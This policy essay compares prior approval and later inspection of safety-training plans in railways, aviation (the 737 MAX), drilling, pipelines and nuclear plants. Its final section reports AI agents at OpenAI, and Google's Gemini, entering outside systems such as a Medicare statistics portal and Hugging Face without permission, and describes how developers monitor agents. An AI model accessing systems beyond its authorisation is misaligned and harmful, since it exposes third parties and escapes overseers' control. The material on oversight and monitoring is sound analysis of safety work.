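The MMS's rules didn't mention the negative-pressure test, and the industry had no standard way of doing it, so the old schools probably wouldn't have taught it well either. The MMS also had to approve BP's procedure for sealing the well, and it did so the day BP applied, four days before the explosion. Officials who approved that procedure so quickly were unlikely to have noticed a missing lesson in a training plan. The commission found that the agency lacked the expertise and resources for its job, which would have weakened any form of review.

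The government broke up the MMS after the accident. Its successors required companies to run a full safety management system, which includes training, and from 2013 required outside auditors to check it. They strengthened the audits and did not bring back the approved schools.

### Pipelines: a written programme that inspectors read later

Federal pipeline rules use "operator" to mean the company, so an "operator qualification" programme is the company's programme for qualifying its workers. The 1999 rule covers tasks that are performed on a pipeline, are part of operating or maintaining it, are required by federal rules, and affect its operation or integrity. This would include checking a pipe for corrosion but not building a new pipeline.

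The company lists these tasks and decides how to evaluate the people who do them and how often to repeat the evaluation. Someone who isn't yet qualified may do a task while a qualified person directs and watches. If a worker may have contributed to an accident, the company must evaluate that worker again. The company did not need anyone's approval to start using the programme. The original rule required it to establish that workers could do the work, but not to train them.

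After explosions in Washington state in 1999 and New Mexico in 2000 killed fifteen people, Congress tightened the system in 2002. It required companies to provide training "as appropriate" and told the Department of Transportation to review every company's programme within three years and verify that it met the standard. Companies went on using their programmes while they waited for review. A company that later made a significant change had to notify the federal or state regulator but did not need its consent.

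Checking control-room staff against a list of individual tasks can miss problems in how they work together. In July 2010 a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan. Controllers in Edmonton saw low pressure and alarms, and decided that a bubble of vapour had separated the oil in the pipe. They restarted the line twice, which pumped out most of the oil that escaped. The leak went on for seventeen hours, until someone from a Michigan gas company telephoned. The NTSB blamed the training of control-centre staff, among other things, and recommended that controllers train as teams. Each controller might have passed an individual evaluation, because the failure lay partly in how they persuaded one another of the wrong explanation.

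A separate federal rule on pipeline control rooms had come out seven months earlier, but companies did not yet have to comply with it. It required them to train controllers to handle abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a discussion of scenarios, and to review the training every year. Companies would send in their procedures if the regulator asked.

### Why the rules differ

| Industry | What the company submits | When it may start | What the regulator can do afterwards |
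|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, most safety staff | A plan listing jobs, rules and courses, or the code of a model programme | On filing | Review the plan and demand corrections within 90 days |
| Railways, signal workers (2024 rule) | A full certification programme | New railways wait for approval; existing ones may carry on | Reject the programme or withdraw approval |
| Airlines | An outline of the curriculum and any further information the FAA requests | After initial approval | Evaluate the results, refuse final approval, order changes |
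| Offshore drilling (2000 rule) | Nothing, unless the regulator asks | When the company is ready | Audit, interview and test staff, order a new plan |
| Pipelines (1999 rule and 2002 law) | Nothing before use; later, notice of significant changes | When the company is ready | Inspect the programme and order changes |

The number of companies explains much of the difference in how regulators check training plans. If a careful review took one official two weeks, reviewing plans from the 1,193 railways, contractors and training organisations in the railway agency's estimate would take one person about 52 years. Reviewing plans from sixty airlines would take about two and a half. The two-week figure is invented, but any realistic figure would leave a similar gap. Regulators can still handle large numbers of companies. MSHA approves plans for hundreds of underground mines by spreading the work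 among its district managers, and the railway agency can use model programmes to cover many companies with one decision.

Model training programmes depend on a job being similar from one company to the next. Track inspection is much the same from one small railway to another, and two airlines may fly identical aircraft. A reviewer who has seen one good plan for such a job can recognise a bad one. Drilling companies persuaded the MMS that their wells and equipment differed too much for a single curriculum, which made a company's own training plan look more attractive than an approved school.

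The pace of change is a less reliable guide to whether regulators should approve training in advance. Companies in all four industries have complained that approval makes it hard to improve training. A public transport association objected that the approval process in the railway agency's 2012 draft rule would stifle new teaching methods. The agency replied in its final rule that companies could use a new method on the day they filed it. But when a technology is new, nobody has yet shown which training works, which is a reason for an outsider to review the training early. The FAA addresses both concerns by letting an airline start using a method under initial approval and then show that it works in practice.

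Accidents seem to determine whether the government acts, but have much less influence on what it does. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear companies got an accreditor for their training programmes. After the Los Angeles collision, Congress asked for approval of railway training, and the agency chose to treat programmes as approved once railways file them. The pipeline explosions led to a review of programmes already in use, and the *Deepwater Horizon* accident led to stronger audits.

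The case for reviewing training plans early probably also depends on how often accidents happen. American railways reported 1,874 train accidents in 2010, most of them minor, so a regulator that waits until after operations begin to review training will soon have evidence about which training is failing. A company drilling in deep water may go for decades without a blowout, so its regulator will learn little by waiting. By that reasoning, early review was more justified for offshore drilling than for railways, but offshore drilling had less of it.

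None of this explains why one agency let track inspectors' training start on filing but required an approval letter before signal workers' programmes could start. Both rules applied to the same railways, and signal work is no more varied than track work. The industry had changed little by May 2026, when the agency reportedly proposed to drop the stricter rule after two years, but the government had changed. An executive order of January 2025 told agencies to identify ten existing rules to eliminate for every new one, and a rule that makes companies wait for permission is an obvious candidate.

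## Whether review before use works better than inspection afterwards

The third and fourth premises of the case for prior approval are that a reviewer can find serious faults in a training plan before the company uses it, and that finding them then justifies the burden of review. The Boeing 737 MAX is the hardest case for the third premise. Before any American airline could fly the aircraft, the FAA decided how much training its pilots needed. The training it approved did not cover software that later contributed to two 737 MAX crashes.

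### What the FAA approved for the 737 MAX

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that thousands of pilots already flew. When a manufacturer updates an aircraft, the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group compares it with the older version and sets the minimum extra training on a scale from A to E. Level B usually means a course on a computer or tablet, and level D usually means training in a full-flight simulator. The decision applies to every American airline that flies the aircraft, so it is more like approving a model course than approving one company's plan.

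Boeing badly wanted level B. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a December 2011 contract in which Boeing promised to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the old version and the new. The staff estimated that Boeing could owe nearly $400 million, which must include aircraft Southwest had only an option to buy. In July 2014, Boeing announced that pilots of the older version would need no simulator course, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision.

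The MAX had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in a steep turn at high speed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the aircraft's horizontal tail to bring the nose down. According to a statement of facts that Boeing accepted when it settled a criminal case with the Department of Justice in 2021, the company told the FAA's training reviewers in June 2015 that MCAS could switch on only during that turn, which airline pilots would not normally make. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the whole range of flying speeds, including the low speeds around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff assessing airworthiness about the change, but not the training reviewers. In August 2016 the training reviewers provisionally chose level B.

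Boeing's technical pilots, whose job was to keep the training reviewers informed, seem to have learned of the change only that November, when MCAS switched on at low speed while one of them was flying a simulator. According to the statement, they did not tell the reviewers about the change and asked them to delete MCAS from the report that would set the training, arguing that pilots would not encounter it in normal flight. The reviewers agreed. The FAA's July 2017 report omitted MCAS, as did the manuals and courses that American airlines based on it. The FAA estimated that a pilot could finish the approved course in about two hours.

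MCAS took its readings from only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down more than twenty times, until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

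The day before the first crash, the same Lion Air aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way with a different crew. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them to cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. As at Davis-Besse, the crew recovered because somebody worked out what was happening. Training could have given every crew a better chance of working it out.

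### Concealment and poor judgement at the FAA

The reviewers could not judge the training that MCAS called for when they had the wrong idea of what it did, and reading Boeing's proposal more carefully would not have corrected it. Boeing also had a worrying test result. The House staff report that in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing did not give this result to the FAA. To this extent the 737 MAX is a failure of disclosure, and says little about how well reviewers judge a plan when they know the facts. (In 2022 a jury acquitted the one Boeing employee whom prosecutors had charged over the affair. The reviewers lacked the information whether or not anyone lied to them.)

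But the FAA also made mistakes. Its airworthiness staff knew that MCAS now worked at low speed, but nobody told the training reviewers, who worked in a separate part of the agency under different managers. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes to an older aircraft were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the "FAA did not focus on the system during certification reviews", the inspector general wrote in a passage quoted by The Columbian.

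The reviewers had also doubted level B for other reasons. In May 2015 their Seattle office listed six new systems that might require more training, and thought at least one would need a full-flight simulator. They later accepted that Boeing had dealt with their concerns, and they may well have been right about those systems, which did not cause the crashes. But if they had insisted on a simulator, pilots would have practised flying the new version before carrying passengers, and one of them might have encountered MCAS.

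The FAA's caution in the winter of 2018, between the two crashes, is harder to excuse than its 2017 decision because concealment explains it much less well. After the Lion Air accident, the training reviewers learned how widely MCAS could operate. The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals, but it did not ground the aircraft or require pilots to practise the emergency in a simulator. The second aircraft crashed more than four months later.

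The FAA and the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers' complaints, also disagreed about whether the people who approve pilot training were properly trained. In 2019 the Office said the FAA had misled Congress about its safety inspectors' qualifications. Fortune (2019) reports that the FAA stood by its answers. In its formal reply, the FAA insisted that all the inspectors who worked on the 737 MAX training decision were fully qualified for it.

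In January 2020, while the aircraft was grounded, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. That September, according to Good Morning America, authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to review the new training. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare both sensors and limit how often it could act. Pilots first had to complete new ground lessons and a full-flight simulator session that included the tail moving without their command. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, during this second review, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

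The third premise therefore holds only if the reviewer knows enough about the system to find faults in the training plan. Prior approval can make this harder, because the power to demand expensive training gives a company a reason to hide information that might justify it. Boeing would have had less reason to hide information from a reviewer who could only give advice. But it would also have been free to sell the MAX with a two-hour course, as it wanted to, so a weaker reviewer would hardly have helped.

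A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring the company to hand over its test results, putting reviewers in the simulator and talking directly to the company's engineers. It can also punish concealment, although this may not change a company quickly. The 2021 settlement required Boeing to run a programme to prevent and detect fraud, but in May 2024 the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had failed to design, implement and enforce one.

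### When companies wrote their own examinations

The NRC has much better evidence on what reviewers find when companies do show them the relevant documents, though this evidence concerns examinations rather than training plans. Until 1995, the NRC or its contractors wrote the licensing examinations for reactor operators. That October, it began a pilot in which companies could volunteer to write the examinations for their own trainees. NRC examiners reviewed every draft, told the company what to change, and had to approve the result before anyone took the examination. They still ran the practical tests themselves.

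Companies had written 102 examinations under the pilot by the end of June 1998. Travers (1998), in *Final Rule -- Requirements for Initial Operator Licensing Examinations*, reported that essentially all of them needed changes, typically between 10 and 20 each. In the 1997 financial year, about 40 per cent of the 41 examinations companies wrote, or roughly 16, needed significant changes to reach the NRC's standard. Examiners had to postpone about 10 per cent, or roughly four, for between a week and a month. Most of the changes were to the multiple-choice questions, where the wrong answers were often so implausible that a candidate could rule them out.

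This supports the third premise, since officials read companies' documents before use, found faults in most of them and got the faults corrected. But it does not show that 40 per cent of training plans have serious faults. Work by the NRC's contractors had often needed a similar number of corrections, so some of the changes were probably ordinary editing. An examination also has a fixed format and questions that a reviewer can check against written rules, whereas noticing that a training plan lacks a simulator session on a broken gauge takes more imagination.

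The pilot also doesn't show that the changes made reactors safer. The NRC never let a company use an uncorrected draft, so nobody could compare the operators who would have passed it with those who passed the corrected version. The pass rates show only that the corrected examinations were about as hard as the NRC's own. Among candidates for the basic operator's licence, 93 per cent passed the companies' written examinations, compared with 94 per cent in 1995, when the NRC and its contractors wrote all the examinations.

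*Proposed Rule* (Callan, 1997) gives a little evidence on what the reviewers missed. It describes 12 examinations from the second half of 1996. NRC headquarters found that a regional office had reviewed one of them poorly and let through several questions that were too easy, although headquarters still thought the examination good enough to license the candidates. Twelve examinations is a small sample, and headquarters might have missed faults too.

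The pilot is most useful for judging whether a reviewer needs a veto. Callan reported that companies tended to resist changes that would make an examination harder. Some NRC examiners feared that training managers would write the easiest examination they could get away with, and one manager had apparently said as much. Practice didn't solve the problem, since only about half of the 17 companies that had written more than one examination by the end of the 1997 financial year kept up or improved their standard, and the others got worse. If the examiners could only have advised, they would surely have lost some of these arguments. Companies may have less reason to resist comments on their training plans, because better training helps candidates pass while a harder examination makes more of them fail, but they may still resist because better training costs money.

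Review took fairly little government staff time. The NRC spent about a third of one employee's working year reviewing, giving and documenting an examination that a company had written, compared with two-thirds when it wrote the examination itself. Its 17 regional staff could therefore handle 50 to 55 examinations a year instead of 25 to 30. Companies' costs varied, but averaged about what they would have paid the NRC to do the work.

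### Inspectors, midwives and safety courses

The best experiment on regulating safety at work tested inspections. California's safety agency chooses some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In a 2012 article in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims was 26 per cent lower. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put companies out of business. They later studied random inspections by the federal agency OSHA and found that each reduced serious injuries by about 9 per cent over five years.

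Because the agency chose the workplaces at random, the inspected companies are unlikely to have been more careful to begin with. Advocates of prior approval therefore have to show that it adds something to inspection, which already works. But the study compared inspection with no inspection, so it cannot show whether approving plans beforehand would have done better. It also counted ordinary injuries, which happen often and have causes an inspector can see, such as a missing guard on a saw. It therefore provides little evidence about an emergency that a control room might face once in fifty years.

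Research on licensing at least concerns permission required before work starts. Between 1900 and 1940 many American states began requiring midwives to have a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by the economist Mark Anderson and three colleagues, used the different dates of these laws to estimate that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent. States that adopted the laws may have been improving medical care in other ways, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

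The midwifery laws show that the state can save lives by checking competence in advance, at least where many practitioners have little or no training. But those laws controlled who could practise, which a state could do by examining applicants without reviewing training plans. Stricter licensing doesn't always help. In a 2000 study, the economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new American air force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing for dentists had no better teeth, although dentists there charged more.

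A third group of studies tests whether safety training works. In 2006 the psychologist Michael Burke and colleagues combined the results of 95 studies with nearly 21,000 participants. They sorted the training by how actively people took part, from lectures and videos to hands-on practice. All the methods improved how people worked, but the most active training was about three times as effective as the least active at teaching knowledge and skills, and was also associated with fewer accidents and injuries. The evidence on injuries is weaker than the evidence on learning. In 2012 Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials and found strong evidence that training changes how workers behave, but not enough to conclude that it reduces injuries or illness.

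None of these training studies involved a regulator, but they support the third premise a little. Before the first class, a reviewer can see from a timetable whether operators will practise an emergency or only hear a lecture about it, and this seems to predict how much they will learn. However, most of the studies concerned everyday hazards, not rare emergencies in control rooms.

No published study seems to directly compare prior approval of training plans with later inspection. Underground mines need real approval and surface stone mines need hardly any, but simply comparing their accidents would not show the effect of approval, because underground mining is more dangerous in so many other ways. The railway agency could run a fairer test by picking half of the new training plans it receives at random, reading those before the companies start, and reading the others a year later. It would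 then know how many serious faults each method found, and how many people had trained under the faulty plans in the meantime.

Even a good experiment could not settle the question by counting catastrophes. Suppose prior approval worked very well and halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each plant from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. After 10,000 plant-years under each system, there would be about ten catastrophes without approval and five with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. For the worst hazards, the fourth premise will therefore have to rest on estimates.

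### What a month's delay costs

An invented example shows what these estimates involve. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new plant's training plan contains a serious fault, and that a reviewer catches half of such faults. Each fault adds 0.001 a year to the chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm. If nobody reviews the plan in advance, an inspector finds the fault after one year. The expected benefit of reviewing the plan before use is:

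0.2 × 0.5 × 0.001 × $50 billion × 1 year = $5 million

If the review keeps the finished plant idle for a month, and each idle month costs $10 million, it isn't worth doing. It would break even at a delay of about two weeks, which would cost about $5 million. A review that caused no delay would easily be worthwhile, since even a third of an employee's year costs far less than that. A month's delay would be justified if the chance of a fault, the share of faults the reviewer catches, or the danger of each fault were twice as high.

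The most doubtful of the invented figures is the one year that the fault is assumed to last. An inspector who visits after twelve months may well overlook a gap in the training for a rare emergency. If the fault would otherwise last five years, finding it in advance is worth $25 million, enough to justify two months of delay. But if an official would read and correct the plan a month after the plant opened, reviewing it beforehand prevents only one month of extra danger, which is worth about $400,000. Much of the case for prior approval therefore depends on how long a fault would last under later inspection.

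The table compares several arrangements under the same assumptions. It excludes reviewers' salaries and the cost of retraining staff, and it measures each benefit relative to leaving the fault in place for a year.

| Arrangement | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval; every plant waits a month | $5 million | $10 million | −$5 million |
| Prior approval; one plant in ten waits a month | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
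| Approval on filing; faults corrected after one month | $4.6 million | None | $4.6 million |
| Approval on filing; faults corrected after six months | $2.5 million | None | $2.5 million |
| Advisory review before use; companies correct half the faults it finds | $2.5 million | None | $2.5 million |

The proportion in the second row comes from the NRC's examination pilot, where examiners postponed about one examination in ten. If regulators could review training plans with as little disruption, prior approval would do nearly as well as very fast approval on filing. In these examples, the speed of the review matters more than who makes the final decision.

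Approval on filing looks good in the table because it never keeps a plant idle, but officials may be slow to read the plans once the plants are open. A company whose plant is idle until its plan is approved will press the regulator for a decision, whereas under approval on filing nobody has much reason to hurry, least of all a company that suspects its plan is weak. Railways may use the deficient parts of a plan while they correct them, which seems tolerable for most railway jobs but less so where a single mistake could kill thousands of people. The regulator would need a firm deadline for reviewing plans, and the power to stop the plant at once if it found a grave problem.

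Regulators can often avoid the choice by reviewing the plan while other preparations continue. The recruits at the invented chemical plant need about four and a half months of training before they can work alone. The company could start teaching on the day it filed the plan, as long as the regulator approved the plan before anyone worked unsupervised. If the reviewer noticed in the second month that no session covered the broken gauge, the company could add one before the recruits finished, and the plant would still open on time. The company might have to repeat some lessons, but a good plan would make that less likely. Airlines already work in a similar way, except that they need the FAA's initial approval before they start teaching.

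This wouldn't help if the plan had to change late or the regulator had a long queue. A rule that automatically approves plans if the regulator hasn't responded within, say, 60 days would protect companies from long waits, but an overworked regulator would then approve its hardest cases without reading them.

### When the plan or the plant changes

A company that needs the regulator's approval for every change to its training plan may stop improving it. An instructor might want to add a lesson after an accident elsewhere. If approval takes three months, two more classes might finish without that lesson, and the instructor may not bother to ask next time. The rule would then undermine the systems approach to training, which depends on revision. Inspecting the course as it currently runs does not create this problem.

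The usual answer is to require consent only for changes that weaken the training, as the NRC does for armed guards at reactors. A company could then add the new lesson at once, but would have to ask before dropping an old one. Some changes are harder to classify. If the company replaces three short simulator sessions with two long ones, its managers may think the training is better and an official may think it is worse. The company could notify the regulator of doubtful changes and go ahead unless the regulator objected within two weeks. The regulator would also need to reread the whole plan every few years to catch small changes that had gradually weakened the training.

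The opposite danger, seen with the 737 MAX, is that the machine changes while the training stays the same. A Boeing technical pilot acknowledged in an email that the FAA's provisional decision held only while there were "no significant systems changes to the airplane". Boeing then let the FAA finish its work with an outdated description of MCAS. A rule that covered only changes to the training course would not have applied, because nobody proposed to change the course. Companies should therefore have to reopen an approved plan whenever they alter the system in a way that might change what its operators need to know. Engineers will not always recognise such a change, so somebody who understands the training should check their list of changes.

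### Leaning on the regulator's approval

Prior approval might also make companies less careful. A manager who would have spent another week looking for gaps may leave this to the reviewer. After an accident, the company can cite the approval in its defence. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with FAA rules, which the House staff treated as proof that the rules were inadequate. Legislators can limit the problem by stating that approval is no defence if the company knew or should have known of a fault. But this would have little effect on a company that an accident would bankrupt anyway.

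The regulator's attitude may also change, because officials who have approved a plan have a reason to defend it. In February 2019, after the first MAX crash, the FAA's head of aviation safety described the accident to congressmen as a "one off" and blamed poor performance by the pilots. He may have believed this, and agencies that approve nothing can be just as defensive. It would still be sensible for different people to approve training and investigate accidents, provided they talk to each other more than the two parts of the FAA did.

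Approval may give everyone else false confidence too. In the invented example, 20 plans in 100 have a serious fault before review and 10 still have one afterwards. Suppose the regulator then inspects approved plants less often, so that the faults the reviewer missed last two years instead of one. The extra year costs an expected $5 million per plant, which cancels the benefit of the review. A regulator that replaces some inspections with prior approval could therefore gain nothing, even if its reviewers were good at their jobs.

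The NRC's endorsement of accreditation in the 1980s raised a similar worry, since its audits of training showed mainly that companies had followed a method. Regulators can reduce false confidence by publishing what the reviewer checked and couldn't check. For a new plant, the regulator might state in the approval letter that nobody has yet seen a trained operator handle a cooling failure with a broken gauge, so that the first inspector would know to check this.

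### Is advice enough?

Advisory review avoids most of these drawbacks, and a company cannot easily blame an official who only made suggestions. Whether it would also catch most of the faults depends on why those faults occur.

The company that ran Three Mile Island trained its operators badly out of ignorance, and would probably have welcomed a letter explaining how the pressuriser behaves during a leak. Boeing knew things about MCAS that the FAA's reviewers didn't, and it stood to pay hundreds of millions of dollars if they demanded more training. It would have strongly resisted a recommendation to put every pilot in a simulator. The companies in the NRC's examination pilot were in between, since they often needed help but also argued against changes that made it harder for their candidates to pass.

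Nobody seems to have counted how many training faults come from ignorance and how many from a wish to save money. If nearly all come from ignorance, advice on training plans will work almost as well as the power to reject them, and will cost less. But if companies often resist advice, it will work best on the companies with the least need for it, and the regulator will want the power to reject plans.

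A regulator could comment on every plan within a fixed time, let the company decide whether to act on ordinary criticisms, and withhold consent only when it found a specific fault that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. It could refuse consent over the missing session on broken gauges, for example, but not over a dull lecture. The company would still have some incentive to hide facts that might lead to a refusal. But most plants would open on time, and the few that had to wait would know what to fix.

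## Who oversees advanced AI inside developers, and what the law asks of their training

A regulator reviewing an AI developer's plan for training its oversight staff would first have to identify those staff. This is easy at a reactor, because the main controls are in one room and the law specifies who may operate them. An AI developer spreads oversight across several teams. The word "training" is also confusing, because AI companies usually use it to mean the computing that produces a model, not the teaching of employees. A law that regulates model training may not cover staff training.

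### The people who watch, test, authorise and respond

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task on its own, such as searching the web or writing and running code. OpenAI's employees use agents to work on the company's own software. A second AI model reads the record of what each agent did and rates how serious any problem is, within 30 minutes of the agent finishing. If something looks wrong, it alerts people on two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent records in about five months.

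People can review only a tiny share of the records. If the monitor flagged a hypothetical one in 10,000 of the 20 million records, the two teams would receive 2,000 cases in five months, or about 13 a day. Their work is more like investigating fraud at a bank than standing watch in a control room, because they read about something that has already happened and decide whether it matters. OpenAI eventually wants the monitor to block actions before agents carry them out, and people would then check the monitor's decisions afterward.

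Employees who give agents their tasks are also part of the oversight. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, and gave users a better view of the model's actions and more control over it before restoring limited access. If everyone who starts such an agent counts as an operator, a training plan might have to cover a large part of the company.

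Other people decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules for models that might cause severe harm. Under these rules, a group of senior safety staff reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. These roles may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

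Leaders presumably make the largest decisions to stop training. In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned run. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its developer's software rewards success.) But staff who work much more closely with the models can now stop training too. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that new monitoring lets staff halt training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

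It is unclear which staff he meant, or whether they need permission first. The answer would affect what a training plan should contain. An employee who can stop an expensive run on her own authority needs practice making that decision under pressure. If she has to call a manager, the manager needs that practice too.

No developer appears to have published a training plan for any of these jobs, meaning a list of tasks with a standard and a test for each. The staff may still be very good, since many presumably arrive with years of experience in computer security or machine learning and companies may train them thoroughly in private, but outsiders can't tell. Most of the public detail concerns OpenAI, which had to explain itself after its incidents in 2026, and other developers may divide the work differently.

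### From the Medicare portal to the prime minister's office

One of those incidents shows in unusual detail how oversight staff behaved. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that the information the agent took has since become public.

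The government later presented to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from them who knew what and when. The table gives Australian dates.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | |
| 12 August (at the latest) | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
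| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 1 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 8 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 5 |

Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government seems to have noticed the breach for the first 54 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of runs from past model tests and training, after the discovery that its agents had broken into the American technology company Hugging Face in July. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not been monitoring the model in the Hugging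 Face incident.

Better staff training would probably have made little difference in those weeks, because employees received no alert to respond to. The company needed an instrument that would alert them, much as the crew at Three Mile Island needed a light that showed the relief valve's actual position.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach and about a weakness in a government website that the government was unaware of. On 1 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone had told him. When the security team finally wrote to Services Australia, it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the email arrived at 2:42 a.m. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to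 Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon's explanation that staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

A good training plan might have helped here. The systems approach to training is meant to identify tasks like deciding whom to tell when an agent has entered an outside system. This task is important and rare, and OpenAI's staff evidently found it difficult, so it would deserve regular practice. If the company's plan had omitted it, a reviewer could reasonably have asked about it even before any agent was known to have hacked a government website, because security teams have long had to decide whom to warn about a breach.

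But a one-page procedure with a deadline might have worked as well as a course, and would have cost much less. And if a senior manager had wanted to wait until the company understood the incident better, well-trained staff might have waited too.

The government's staff were also slow. They found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox about 36 hours after it arrived, did their first checks after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI could not control how Services Australia handled its mail, but a phone call to a minister's office would have avoided much of the delay.

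At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet, and would warn anyone affected without waiting until it fully understood what had happened. He said the alarm had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The Medicare case had taken 83 days. This is one case, described by the company, but it suggests that better monitoring and a simpler rule can speed up a response without a new training course.

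The Medicare breach only weakly supports the premise that operators can cause or prevent a catastrophe. Faster staff could have closed a security hole sooner, but Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese called the direct consequences minor. A similar delay would have mattered far more after an agent had damaged a hospital's systems.

Oversight now also includes searching old records for breaches that nobody noticed at the time, and it is hard to know how many there were. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Mynavi News reports that Google acknowledged in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May. Anthropic's head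 of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches like OpenAI's of Australian government websites and found none.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Several governments now regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. None of the measures below appears to require anyone to approve the training of oversight staff before they start work.

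| Measure | Status | Does it cover developers' oversight staff? | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Applied from February 2025 | Some of them, outside research and development | General "AI literacy" |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only where the system counts as high-risk | Overseers need suitable training |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Yes, through the company's duty to manage risk | Testers need suitable expertise |
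| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Indirectly; it also protects them as whistleblowers | No course or test |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Indirectly | No known requirement |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Perhaps, through the audits | No known requirement |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Perhaps, through internal controls | No known requirement |
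| Australia's proposal | Announced in November 2026, with no draft law | Undecided | Not among the announced duties |

### European rules on competent overseers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act has the clearest requirement for trained overseers. A company that uses a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Overseers need authority as well as training because they are of limited use if they can't stop anything. Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interrupt it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

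The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, not its capability. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as serving as a safety component in certain regulated products. If an AI developer used an AI system to rank job applicants, Article 26 would require a trained person to oversee it. The article would not normally apply to an employee at the same company who oversees an experimental agent with internet access.

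These duties also have not started, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, companies will not need approval for the training they give their overseers.

Article 4 is broader. From February 2025 it required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the staff who deal with them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that it and national governments instead encourage companies to do this. Even as first written, the article set no syllabus or examination and did not require companies to show their courses to a regulator before using them. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so it leaves out much of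 what developers' oversight staff do.

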